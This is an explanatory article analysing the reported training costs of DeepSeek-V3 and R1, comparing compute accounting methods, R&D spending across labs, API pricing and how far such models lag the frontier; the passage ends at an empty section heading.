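# What Low-Cost Near-Frontier AI Models Show About Spending, Research Efficiency and Distillation

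## What is being compared, and when does it count as a natural experiment?

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company affiliated with a hedge fund, released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. V3 is a large language model, a program that learns from a very large body of text how to continue a passage, which lets it answer questions, write code and solve mathematics problems. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the cost of the final training run, which produces the released model, at $5.576 million, not counting earlier experiments. Estimates for American models of the time were far higher. Stanford's AI Index, for example, put the computing cost of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at about $170 million. DeepSeek published test scores for V3 close to those of GPT-4o, a leading model from the US company OpenAI. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, which it made by training V3 further in step-by-step reasoning.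 R1 scored about as well as o1, the reasoning model OpenAI had released in September 2024.

Stock markets reacted a week later, once outside analyses of R1 had circulated. Between the close of trading on 24 January and the close on 27 January, Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, lost 17.0% of its value, an index of semiconductor companies lost 9.1% and the Nasdaq 100 lost 3.0%, according to Taboga (2026), *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*. Nvidia's loss was over $589 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia loses $589 billion in market cap*. Taboga thinks investors took the low training cost as news about how many chips the industry would need. A later episode supports this explanation. When another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026 at about the same prices as its American rivals, the Nasdaq 100 again fell about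 3% (3.1%), but Nvidia fell only 4.6%. Both episodes overlapped with company earnings reports, and Taboga does not estimate how much of either fall the models caused.

A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date. A near-frontier model is one whose scores match those the frontier reached within about the past year. The lag is the time between a capability level first appearing at the frontier and another model reaching it. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 were near-frontier models whose reported computing was a small fraction of what the largest US companies used. The question is why such a large difference in computing produced such a small difference in scores. DeepSeek may have had better methods. It may also have saved by arriving later or by learning from stronger models. The spending figures or the scores may also be misleading.

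### What goes into a model

Training a language model means adjusting its billions of internal numbers, called parameters. Developers first split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pre-training, the model learns to predict each next token in a very large body of text, 14.8 trillion tokens for V3. In post-training, developers train it further on chosen examples or through reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many answers to a problem and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. DeepSeek reports that about 96% of the chip time in V3's final run went to pre-training.

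The most visible ingredient is computing power, or "compute". A model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used in its training run. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, worked out V3's pre-training compute from the model's design. Training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token, V3 uses 37 billion parameters on each token, and it processed 14.8 trillion tokens. Multiplying these gives about 3e24 FLOP, where 3e24 means 3 followed by 24 zeros.

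That sum uses 37 billion parameters, although V3 has 671 billion in total, because V3 is a mixture-of-experts model and each token passes through only a small part of it. A model of the same total size that used every parameter on every token would have needed about 18 times as much arithmetic for the same text.

Companies more often report GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour. V3's pre-training took about 2.66 million GPU-hours on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips. GPU-hours do not convert to FLOP at a fixed rate, because chips differ in speed and spend part of their time waiting for data from each other. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's chips did about 23% of the arithmetic they could have done in theory.

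A final run also depends on earlier work. R&D compute is all the computing a laboratory uses to develop a model, including experiments, failed runs and the generation of synthetic data (training text that a model writes). It matters here because researchers depend on it to find better methods, since they must run experiments to learn which ideas work. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) tries to measure this dependence.

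The other ingredients are harder to count. Laboratories need data, and research staff who can choose and filter it and design the model. They also draw on published knowledge, including papers and open weights, which are trained parameters that a developer releases for anyone to download. V3, for example, is a Transformer, a network design published in 2017 that nearly all language models now use.

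Finally, laboratories can use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capabilities of the larger model it learned from while using about 3% of the training compute. DeepSeek has openly distilled its own models. It trained V3 partly on reasoning answers from an internal version of R1, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how it later distilled R1 into several smaller models. Training on the outputs of a competitor's model is technically similar but much more contentious.

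### Equal scores and unequal compute

The usual way to put compute and methods on one scale is a short formula:

E = C × A

Here C is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency, which is how much capability a given amount of training compute yields, relative to the methods of some reference date. If new methods let a laboratory reach the same score with a third of the compute, A has risen from 1 to 3. E is effective compute, the amount the laboratory would have needed to reach that score with the old methods. Capability rises with E, so a laboratory can improve its models by using more chips or by using them better. "Algorithmic" is a loose term here. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that much of the measured gain in A probably comes from better training data.

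A made-up example shows how people use the formula and where it goes wrong. Suppose laboratory X trains a model with 1e26 FLOP and methods for which A is 1, so its effective compute, E, is 1e26. Laboratory Y gets the same scores with 1e25 FLOP. If equal scores mean equal E, then Y's A must be 10, and Y looks ten times as efficient as X.

Suppose that Y trained its model a year after X, and that the methods available to everyone improved threefold during that year. X would need only about 3.3e25 FLOP if it started again on Y's date, so Y's advantage over X at the same date is a factor of 3.3. Suppose also that Y trained partly on answers from X's model, and would have needed three times as much compute without them. Y's own methods are then only about 1.1 times as good as X's. If the tests also overstated Y's model, which was really only as capable as models with half the effective compute,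 the figure drops to about 0.56 and Y is the less efficient laboratory. Each final run's score and compute are the same in all of these cases.

The tenfold figure is therefore a fair estimate of Y's skill only if nothing else differs. Published comparisons often start the same way. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), for instance, compares V3's 2.788 million GPU-hours with the 30.84 million for Llama 3.1 405B, which scored about the same or worse, and treats the elevenfold gap as evidence that better algorithms can raise capability without more compute. The paper notes that some people doubt DeepSeek's number.

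In the example, the threefold gain from waiting a year is catch-up progress, the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a capability that some model already has. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) distinguishes this from efficiency progress at the frontier. Anyone with release dates, scores and compute estimates can measure catch-up progress directly. Measuring efficiency progress at the frontier requires estimating how well older methods would have done with today's compute, and usually nobody has run that experiment.

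Another weakness of the formula is that A may depend on C. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared how much training compute small models with different designs needed. According to Epoch AI's account, a modern Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM (an older kind of network) at 1e15 FLOP, and 26 times as efficient at 3e16 FLOP. If many improvements behave this way, a method that barely helps a small laboratory may help a large one a great deal, and there is no single A to compare between them. These experiments stopped at about 1e18 FLOP, roughly a millionth of V3's training compute, so they are weak evidence about models of V3's size.

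### Four conditions

Randomised trials address the "nothing else differs" problem by assigning people to groups at random. Nobody can randomly assign compute budgets to AI laboratories, so the best available substitute is a natural experiment. *Using natural experiments to evaluate population health and health system interventions* (Craig, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) defines this broadly as an event or process outside the researcher's control that divides a population into groups with different degrees of exposure to something. The groups also have to be similar in other respects. A well-known example is a study by the economists David Card and Alan Krueger (Nobel Prize, *Natural experiments help answer important questions*, 2021). In the early 1990s, New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour while neighbouring Pennsylvania did not. Card and Krueger compared fast-food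 restaurants on both sides of the border and found that the increase had no effect on the number of employees.

For the low-cost models to work in the same way, with compute in the place of the minimum wage, four things would have to hold:

1. Compute differs between laboratories for reasons unrelated to their skill.
2. Outsiders know how much compute each laboratory used.
3. Outsiders can measure how capable each model is.
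4. The laboratory with little compute does not benefit from the work of the laboratory with a lot.

The Nobel Prize article also shows why the reason for a difference matters. American men born in the 1930s earned about 7% more for each extra year of schooling, but people choose how long to study, and those who choose more may differ in talent or ambition. Joshua Angrist and Alan Krueger got around this by using date of birth, which pupils don't choose but which affected how early they could leave school. AI laboratories mostly choose their own budgets. The closest equivalent to date of birth is the US export controls that limit sales of advanced chips to China, which Carnegie Endowment (2025) named as the likely cause of DeepSeek's efficiency.

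Even if the controls did set the budgets, the comparison has a selection problem, because DeepSeek drew the attention of investors and researchers by scoring well. If twenty laboratories had each trained a model with 3e24 FLOP and only one model had been better than mediocre, that one would still have made the news, but it would be weak evidence of what that much compute usually produces. The choice of the expensive model matters as well. One commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* said Llama 3.1 405B was widely believed to have used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient algorithms. If that is right, part of the elevenfold gap is due to Meta's inefficiency.

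DeepSeek states that its $5.576 million training cost leaves out earlier research and experiments, and Gregory Allen made the same point in testimony to the US House science committee. Such omissions can greatly change a comparison. Suppose one developer used 1 unit of compute on its final run and 9 on experiments, while another used 10 on its final run and 20 on experiments. The gap is tenfold between the final runs but threefold between the totals. Developers of closed models often do not publish their training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it. When a model is trained by distillation, the usual count also leaves out the compute that went into the model it learned from.

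Whether two models look equal can depend on the benchmark, a fixed set of test questions or tasks. DeepSeek's own results put V3 close to GPT-4o on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge (88.5 to 87.2), but well ahead on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems (90.2 to 74.6), and well behind on SimpleQA, which tests recall of facts (24.9 to 38.2).

Developers also decide which results to publish. DeepSeek gave scores for both R1 and o1 on 11 benchmarks, and o1 scored higher on 6 of them. Epoch AI called that about as close as a comparison could be, but still expected o1 to be somewhat better overall, because laboratories tend to publish results on benchmarks that favor their own models. A laboratory can also tune a model to score well on popular benchmarks in ways that do not improve it in ordinary use.

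A **spillover** is a benefit that one laboratory gets from another's work, through papers, open weights, staff who change employers, or model outputs. If restaurants in Pennsylvania had raised their wages to keep up with New Jersey, Card and Krueger would have learned much less from comparing the two states. The framework in *Conceptualising natural and quasi experiments in public health* includes a question about whether the control group is independent and free of spill-over effects.

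AI laboratories are clearly not independent in this sense, although it is hard to measure how much each one gains from the others. DeepSeek had a first version of R1 within a couple of months of o1's release. MIRI points out that when a laboratory reaches a new level of capability, it shows everyone else that the level is possible, and rivals can act on that without seeing a paper or any model outputs.

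The kinds of spillover also differ in whom they help. A published method is open to every laboratory, including the one at the frontier, so it can raise A for all of them. Distillation mainly helps laboratories that are behind. In Epoch AI's example, a developer whose largest training run so far is 1e25 FLOP can use distillation to reach its existing capabilities with less compute, but not to exceed them with the same 1e25 FLOP.

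## What did DeepSeek-V3 and R1 cost, by each way of counting?

News reports and analysts have put DeepSeek's costs at $294,000, $5.6 million and $1.6 billion. All of these could be right, because they count different things. The $294,000 covers the extra training that turned V3 into R1, and the $5.6 million covers V3's final training run. The $1.6 billion is an outside estimate of what DeepSeek and High-Flyer, the hedge fund that founded it, paid for all the servers they share. A comparison with an American company is fair only if both sides count the same things.

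### V3's final run

DeepSeek divides V3's chip time into three stages. Context extension is further training that lets the model handle longer inputs, up to 128,000 tokens.

| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Context extension | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

DeepSeek's $5.576 million figure for V3 is an estimate of what renting the chips would have cost. DeepSeek measured the hours used and assumed a price of $2 per chip per hour. The company was not billed that amount because, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, the 2,048 chips were its own cluster. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use rental prices from $1.50 to $3.00 an hour, which would put the cost of V3's hours between $4.2 million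 and $8.4 million.

DeepSeek also says it never had to return to an earlier saved version of the model during the run, so the hours include no repeated training. Like the dollar total, the hours exclude the earlier experiments.

Most of the total can be checked with arithmetic, though many people doubted it when R1 came out. DeepSeek reports that each trillion tokens took 3.7 days on 2,048 chips, or about 180,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, 14.8 trillion tokens would take 2.66 million GPU-hours, or about 55 days, which matches the table.

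To do V3's pre-training compute (more exactly, 3.3e24 FLOP) in 2.66 million GPU-hours, each chip would have had to average about 3.4e14 operations per second. An H800 can do at most about 1.5e15 per second in 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format that DeepSeek used for part of the calculation. Utilisation, the share of that maximum achieved, would then be the 23% that Epoch AI estimated. Against the chip's lower 16-bit maximum, it would be about 35%. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% for pre-training on these chips.

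DeepSeek's claim therefore doesn't imply unusual efficiency. If the chips had run at 35% of their 8-bit maximum, the same run would have taken only about 1.7 million GPU-hours. Epoch AI concluded that the reported cost was, if anything, high for a model of this design, and attributed this to the time chips spend exchanging data in a mixture-of-experts run. The model's experts (the sub-networks it divides tokens among) sit on different chips, so tokens have to travel between chips in most layers. Epoch AI calculated that one of the several transfers would have taken over 11 days if all of it had gone over the cluster's slower network.

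Outsiders can confirm the number of parameters used in this check, because DeepSeek published the weights, but they have to take the number of tokens on trust. The check shows only that the reported hours were enough. DeepSeek could still have used more hours than it reported and run its chips less efficiently.

Press (2025), in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics*, checked V3's reported figures against general formulas for the cost of training a model of a given size. A common rule of thumb is about 20 training tokens per parameter. For V3's 671 billion parameters this gives 13.4 trillion tokens, close to the 14.8 trillion reported. The formulas then give 2.9e24 FLOP, about 2.5 million GPU-hours and $2.9 million, against the reported 2.8 million hours and $5.6 million. Most of the difference in dollars comes from the assumed price. Press assumes $10,000 per chip per year, or about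 $1.14 an hour, mainly to cover buying the chip. He notes that operating costs might add 50% to 100%, which would raise his estimate to between $4.4 million and $5.8 million.

The agreement is partly luck, because two of Press's choices roughly cancel out. He assumes that DeepSeek did most of the training on stretches of about 32,000 tokens, which accounts for over 40% of his FLOP total, but the company reached that length only in the context extension stage. He also counts a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, where Epoch AI counts two, and this lowers his total. Separately, he applies the 20-token rule to all 671 billion parameters. The rule would give under a trillion tokens if he applied it to only the 37 billion active ones. His formulas are therefore good evidence that a run like V3's costs millions of dollars and not tens of millions, but weak evidence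 about the number of tokens.

Overall, $5.6 million is probably about right for what it covers. Epoch AI found no evidence that DeepSeek had underreported it.

### What R1 added

The first version of the R1 paper, in January 2025, gave no training cost. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek Debates*, an article from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, argued that this was deliberate, because the compute figure would have shown that DeepSeek had more chips than it let on. The figure came out in September 2025 with the peer-reviewed version in the journal *Nature*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, whose supplementary material lists the costs:

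| Step | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Training R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating example answers | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Training R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

DeepSeek made a preliminary model, R1-Zero, from the pre-trained version of V3 using only reinforcement learning, without any worked examples. It reasoned well, but its answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek started again from the pre-trained V3 and alternated reinforcement learning with training on example answers.

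The GPU-hours fit the cluster DeepSeek describes, since 512 chips running for 198 hours make 101,000 GPU-hours and 512 chips running for 80 hours make 41,000. DeepSeek says the second run took "about 4 days, or roughly 80 hours", but four full days is 96 hours, which would add about 8,000 GPU-hours, or $16,000.

The press repeated the $294,000 figure widely, often without its context. A Reuters report carried by CTV News gave R1's total training time as 80 hours, leaving out the 198 hours for R1-Zero. It also compared the $294,000 with a 2023 remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that training foundation models had cost much more than $100 million. But Altman was talking about whole models, and R1 is V3 with extra training, so the comparable figure for R1 is about $5.9 million, including V3's cost. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* made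 clear that the $294,000 came on top of the roughly $6 million for the base model.

R1's table, like V3's, leaves out experiments. DeepSeek first tried its methods on a smaller model with 30 billion parameters, using Nvidia A100s, an older chip, but does not state how many hours that took.

The disclosure also made it possible to grade an outside estimate. In January 2025 Epoch AI had put the cost of getting from V3 to R1 at about $1 million, which was 3.4 times too high. It reasoned that the compute for reinforcement learning depends on how much text the model writes and learns from, and is roughly

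steps × questions per step × answers per question × tokens per answer × active parameters × 8 operations.

Some of these numbers were in the January paper or could be read off its charts. Epoch AI had to guess the numbers of questions and answers, so it used those from an earlier DeepSeek project.

| R1-Zero's training | Epoch AI's estimate | DeepSeek's disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 8,000 | 10,400 |
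| Questions per step | 1,024 | 32 |
| Answers per question | 64 | 16 |
| Answers in total | 524 million | 5.3 million |
| GPU-hours | about 500,000 | 101,000 |

Epoch AI overestimated the number of answers by a factor of about 100, but the GPU-hours by a factor of only about 5, because a second error partly offset the first. It assumed that the chips would be as busy as in pre-training, at about 23% of their maximum. If the 5.3 million answers averaged 4,000 tokens, as Epoch AI estimated, the disclosed hours imply a utilisation of only about 1%, or about 2% if the answers were twice as long. Epoch AI had considered 5% unrealistically low. Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently than pre-training because the model has to write its answers one token at a time, and the simulation by Denain and Wu allows for values down to about 1%. The chips may also have done other work in those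 hours that the published settings do not show.

Epoch AI had warned that the numbers of questions and answers were its largest source of uncertainty and that its estimate could be too high or too low. It had also checked the estimate against the prices DeepSeek charged customers for generating text, which gave a range of $600,000 to $2.2 million. This check was not independent, because it used the same guess of 2 trillion generated tokens and so repeated the error.

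The error matters for comparisons with American companies. Outsiders could check V3's cost closely because DeepSeek had published nearly every input, but they have to guess most of the inputs for closed models such as OpenAI's. One guess here was off by a factor of 100, and a published cost estimate for a closed model could easily be wrong by a factor of 3 or more.

The disclosed cost was lower than the outside estimate, which is also some evidence against the suspicion that DeepSeek was hiding a large expense in R1's training. But the figure is DeepSeek's own, and peer review does not include an audit of chip usage.

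### The research behind the final run

The next way of counting includes R&D compute. Laboratories usually test ideas on small models and put only the successful ones into a large run. *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, an Interconnects post by a researcher at the Ai2 institute, reports that the researcher's team trained about 1,000 trial versions before settling on the method for its Tülu 3 models. A count of the final run would include only one of them.

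The author guesses that V3's pre-training experiments took 2 to 4 times as much compute as the reported run. At $2 per GPU-hour, they would add $11 million to $22 million, for a total of $17 million to $28 million. The author bases this guess on how such laboratories usually work, not on information from DeepSeek.

It is also hard to say where the V3 project began. V3 uses a memory-saving technique called multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek had developed for V2, its previous model. Patel and colleagues write that developing it took a team several months and a lot of GPU time. An accountant could charge that expense to V2, V3 or both. Interconnects' multiple also excludes the compute for the early version of R1 that supplied some of V3's training answers.

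Figures from other companies give a second way to estimate the missing part. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, based on press reports of documents OpenAI had shown investors. The documents listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research compute, but the $1 billion was one year's share of a cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, so it counted $2 billion for research. It then estimated that the final training runs of the models OpenAI released or announced over about a year, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and the video model Sora Turbo, cost about $500 million, or about 10% of the total.

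Both parts of that ratio are uncertain. The investor documents were from September 2024 and included projections for the rest of the year. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 an hour. The cost of GPT-4.5 alone therefore ranges from about $130 million, using all the low values, to about $1.2 billion, using all the high ones.

Better data became available in January 2026, when the Chinese AI companies MiniMax and Z.ai listed in Hong Kong and had to publish their R&D compute spending. Denain and Wu compared this spending with their own estimates of what the final training runs cost for each company's released models. To allow for the delay between training and release, they matched each year's spending with models released a quarter later. Final runs made up 22.6% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6%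 at OpenAI.

The MiniMax share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose final run could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models the share falls to 12.2%, but that figure is too low because the total still includes the research on them. The Z.ai total covers only computing services bought from other companies, not the hardware Z.ai owns. All three shares measure spending. Final runs probably account for a larger share of FLOP, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often.

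If DeepSeek's final run was 22.6% of its R&D compute, the total cost of that compute would be about $25 million. The total would be $45 million at Z.ai's share and $58 million at OpenAI's. It is not clear which share suits DeepSeek best. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to use more of their compute for final runs, because they can learn from the leaders what works and so need fewer experiments. MiniMax fits this pattern, but Z.ai does not. A company's share for a whole year is also an imperfect guide to its share for a single model. Together with the guess from Interconnects, these estimates of V3's R&D compute range from $17 million to $58 million, or 3 to 10 times the headline figure.

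### The $1.6 billion estimate

The largest figure comes from Patel and colleagues, who estimated on 31 January 2025 that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion and that operating them cost a further $944 million. They called the $6 million figure for V3 "wrong" and compared it to treating the cost of one part as the cost of the whole product.

They based their estimate on the chips they believed DeepSeek had access to, around 50,000 from Nvidia's Hopper generation. That generation includes the H100 and two versions that Nvidia made for China under the export rules, the H800 and the H20. About 10,000 were H800s and about 10,000 were H100s. Most of the rest were presumably H20s, which have much less computing power. High-Flyer had also bought 10,000 A100s in 2021. DeepSeek and High-Flyer shared the chips and used them for trading, serving customers, research and training.

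The $1.6 billion estimate works out to $32,000 per chip for 50,000 chips. heise online's *DeepSeek*, a German report, takes the estimate to cover 60,000 chips, probably because it includes the A100s, which gives about $27,000 each. Both figures are close to the $30,000 market price that Interconnects uses for an H100, so any large error in the estimate would have to come from the number of chips.

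That number is hard to verify. It comes from a model of chip supply that SemiAnalysis sells, and DeepSeek has not published a count. Interconnects cites estimates of 20,000 to 50,000 chips, measured in A100 equivalents. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, told CNBC that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s. According to Heise online, he may have confused the H100 with the whole Hopper generation. Sherwood News found no evidence that DeepSeek had obtained smuggled H100s. In June 2025, however, US officials told Reuters that DeepSeek had acquired "large volumes" of H100s after the export controls began, according to CTV News. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s.

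One part of the estimate gained support in September 2025, when DeepSeek disclosed R1's cost and acknowledged for the first time that it owned A100s, though it did not say how many.

None of this contradicts the $5.6 million figure. V3's final run used 2,048 chips for about two months, or 2.8 million GPU-hours. That is 0.6% of the roughly 438 million GPU-hours that 50,000 chips could supply in a year. The research for V3 would also have fitted easily. Even if the final run was only 9.6% of V3's R&D compute, the whole project needed about 29 million GPU-hours, which roughly 3,300 chips could supply in a year. Buying V3's 2,048 chips at $30,000 each would have cost about $61 million, but they remained in use after the run ended.

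The small share also means that V3's cost is almost no evidence about the size of the fleet. DeepSeek could have trained V3 whether it had 5,000 chips or 50,000. Patel and colleagues were right that the $5.6 million was not DeepSeek's total spending, but DeepSeek had never claimed that it was. A later note in the Interconnects post also attributes the misleading figure to the public reaction, not to DeepSeek's paper.

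Interconnects guessed that a year of DeepSeek's operations cost about $500 million. It noted that the V3 paper lists 139 technical authors, whose salaries alone could exceed $10 million a year. The $500 million figure is broadly compatible with the server estimate, because $1.6 billion comes to $400 million a year before operating costs if the servers last four years. However, both figures depend on similar assumptions about the number of chips, so their agreement adds little evidence for either.

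### Which comparisons are like for like

The table compares DeepSeek with four other companies, using the same three ways of counting. The figures for final runs are estimates, except DeepSeek's, and for the other companies they cover all the models released in about a year.

| | Final runs | R&D compute | Company total |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | $5.6M (V3 only) | $17M to $58M (V3 only, estimated) | $1.6B in servers plus $944M to operate them (Patel and colleagues), or about $500M a year (Interconnects) |
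| MiniMax | about $32M | $141M (year to September 2025) | $314M (first nine months of 2025) |
| Z.ai | about $27M | $216M (year to June 2025) | $312M (first half of 2025) |
| OpenAI | about $480M | about $5B (2024) | at least $6.8B (2024, compute only) |
| Anthropic | no estimate | $4.1B (2025) | $9.7B (2025) |

The company totals for MiniMax, Z.ai and Anthropic come from Epoch AI, which used listing documents for the first two and, for Anthropic, press reports of projections from December 2025. The totals include staff and the cost of serving customers. R&D compute was 42% of Anthropic's expenses, 45% of MiniMax's and 59% of Z.ai's. Epoch AI puts MiniMax's R&D compute at $142 million for the first nine months of 2025, but Denain and Wu give slightly less, $141 million, for a longer period that also includes the last quarter of 2024. Either the two sources use different definitions or one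 has the wrong period.

Only figures in the same column are roughly comparable, and many comparisons made in January 2025 mixed columns. For example, DeepSeek looks about 900 times cheaper than OpenAI if V3's $5.6 million is compared with OpenAI's $5 billion of R&D compute, but the first figure covers one training run and the second covers a year of model development.

The fairest comparison with OpenAI is between single final runs, measured in FLOP, because this removes differences in chip prices. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4o, whose scores V3 roughly matched, took between 1e25 and 5e25 FLOP. V3 took 3.3e24, so by that estimate GPT-4o took 3 to 15 times as much. The elevenfold gap in GPU-hours between V3 and Llama 3.1 405B is also between final runs, as is the gap with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Patel and colleagues say cost tens of millions of dollars to train. These gaps are large, but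 they are about 3 to 15 times rather than hundreds.

For R1, the comparable American figure is the extra compute that OpenAI used to turn a base model into o1. Nobody outside OpenAI knows that figure, so Epoch AI assumed a wide range, from 1% to 30% of the base model's compute, for each of OpenAI's reasoning models. Training R1 added about 5% to the GPU-hours used for V3. The share would be smaller if measured in FLOP, since the chips were idle for much of the reinforcement learning.

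The R&D compute figures are hard to compare because DeepSeek's covers one model, while OpenAI's covers a year of work on many models, including a video generator. The company totals are easier to compare. By Interconnects' guess, DeepSeek spent about $500 million a year. OpenAI spent at least $6.8 billion in 2024, about 14 times as much. OpenAI rented nearly all its compute that year, so its total is a yearly expense and isn't comparable to the $1.6 billion price of DeepSeek's servers, which will last for several years. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has since committed to about $50 billion of compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

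Allen told the US House science committee that commentators were wrong to say V3 proved companies could develop and serve highly capable AI without huge numbers of advanced chips. The table partly supports him, because every company in it spent several times as much on developing models as on the final runs that produced them. A laboratory with only enough compute for V3's final run could have trained V3 if given the finished design and data, but it could not have developed them itself.

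### Why a low price does not show a low training cost

Many people also took DeepSeek's low prices as evidence that its models were cheap to train. When R1 came out, DeepSeek charged $2.20 per million output tokens through its API, which lets other companies' software use the model. OpenAI charged $60 for o1, about 27 times as much.

A company's revenue from a model has to cover the cost of running it, which the company pays for every token, and the cost of training it, which the company pays once and can spread over all the tokens it ever sells. The rest is profit. For a popular model, training is often the smallest of these three parts, as DeepSeek's own figures show.

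A few weeks after releasing R1, DeepSeek published one day of data on serving V3 and R1. The Decoder reports that the models processed 608 billion input tokens and wrote 168 billion output tokens on an average of 226.75 servers with eight H800s each. At $2 per chip per hour, this comes to $87,072 a day. At that rate, serving the two models for 64 days would cost as much as V3's final training run. Even if output tokens accounted for the entire serving cost, they would cost about 52 cents per million.

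At that volume, DeepSeek would sell about 61 trillion output tokens in a year. Spreading V3's $5.6 million over them adds about 9 cents per million tokens. If V3 had cost ten times as much to train, it would add 91 cents. Either amount is small next to the $57.80 difference between R1's price and o1's, so a buyer could not have told from the prices whether V3 had cost $5 million or $50 million.

Most of the price difference must come from the profit margin or the cost of serving. Epoch AI thought it was mostly OpenAI's margin and that DeepSeek was selling at little more than cost. Patel and colleagues also thought DeepSeek was selling at cost, to gain market share. DeepSeek's data do not fit the view that it was selling near cost very well. According to The News International's *DeepSeek boasts 545% daily profitability potential*, the company calculated that the day's usage could in theory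 have brought in $562,027, or 545% more than it cost to serve. It added that its actual revenue was substantially lower, so its real margin is unknown. The calculation also leaves out staff and research costs.

Serving costs depend on choices unrelated to training. A company can lower its cost per token by processing many customers' requests together on the same chips, but each customer then waits longer. It can also limit the length of the input. In a later article, SemiAnalysis found that DeepSeek offered a context window of 64,000 tokens, among the shortest of the major providers, and described the short window as one of the trade-offs that let DeepSeek sell cheaply with few chips. Other companies served the same model at the same price with windows more than 2.5 times as long.

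Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 Thinking, a reasoning model that came out a month before R1, was considerably cheaper to use than R1, according to Patel and colleagues. Google is one of the largest spenders on AI computing, and the model's low price doesn't show how much Google spent to train it.

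## How close to the frontier were these models when they came out?

Two common measures of how close a model is to the frontier are the score gap, which is the difference between its result and the best result on the same test at the same time, and the lag in months. They can leave very different impressions. In October 2026, Bloomberg Intelligence reported that the top Chinese models were 3% behind their American rivals on benchmark scores, down from 15% earlier in the year, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash had scored 81.1 on LiveBench, a collection of questions and puzzles, against 83.4 for Anthropic's best model. Eleven days later, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a new estimate that, on cyber tasks, the best open-weight model was 6 to 7 months behind closed models, whose developers keep the weights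 private.

A 3% gap can mean different things on different tests. On a test where every strong model scores near the top, a large difference in ability may produce a gap of only a few points. Measuring how many months a model trails the frontier puts every test on the same scale, but this method has other problems. V4.1 Flash was sixth on LiveBench, where only three of the top 15 models were Chinese.

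### Turning scores into months

The calculation starts from a frontier curve, which is the highest score that any closed model had reached by each date. For a new model with score S and release date D, the next step is to find T, the earliest date on which a closed model had scored S or higher. Then

lag = D − T

yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, applies this formula to the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that combines many benchmarks into one score. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, scored 51. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier, so the lag was 3.4 months. The best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, scored 60.

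Epoch AI has its own combined score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored 126 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 150. Epoch AI (2026) published the scores and release dates, which are enough to calculate how far DeepSeek's early models lagged behind the frontier and, for comparison, how far Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 did.

| Model | Release date | ECI | First closed model to score as high | Lag | Gap to the best model that day |
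|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 26 Dec 2024 | 133.1 | o1-preview, 12 Sep 2024 | 105 days | 9.7 points |
| R1 | 20 Jan 2025 | 139.9 | o1, 17 Dec 2024 | 34 days | 3.0 points |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 Apr 2026 | 151.6 | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 Nov 2025 | 153 days | 6.1 points |

Kimi K2.6 had a smaller score gap than V3 but a longer lag. The frontier curve rises in steps, each time a new model beats the record, so a model's lag jumps when its score crosses one of those steps. V3's lag would have been 9 days if it had scored 137, four points higher, and at least six months if it had scored just under 130, three points lower. Epoch AI's uncertainty range for V3 is 130.2 to 137.9, so the lag for a single model is a rough figure.

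### V3 and R1

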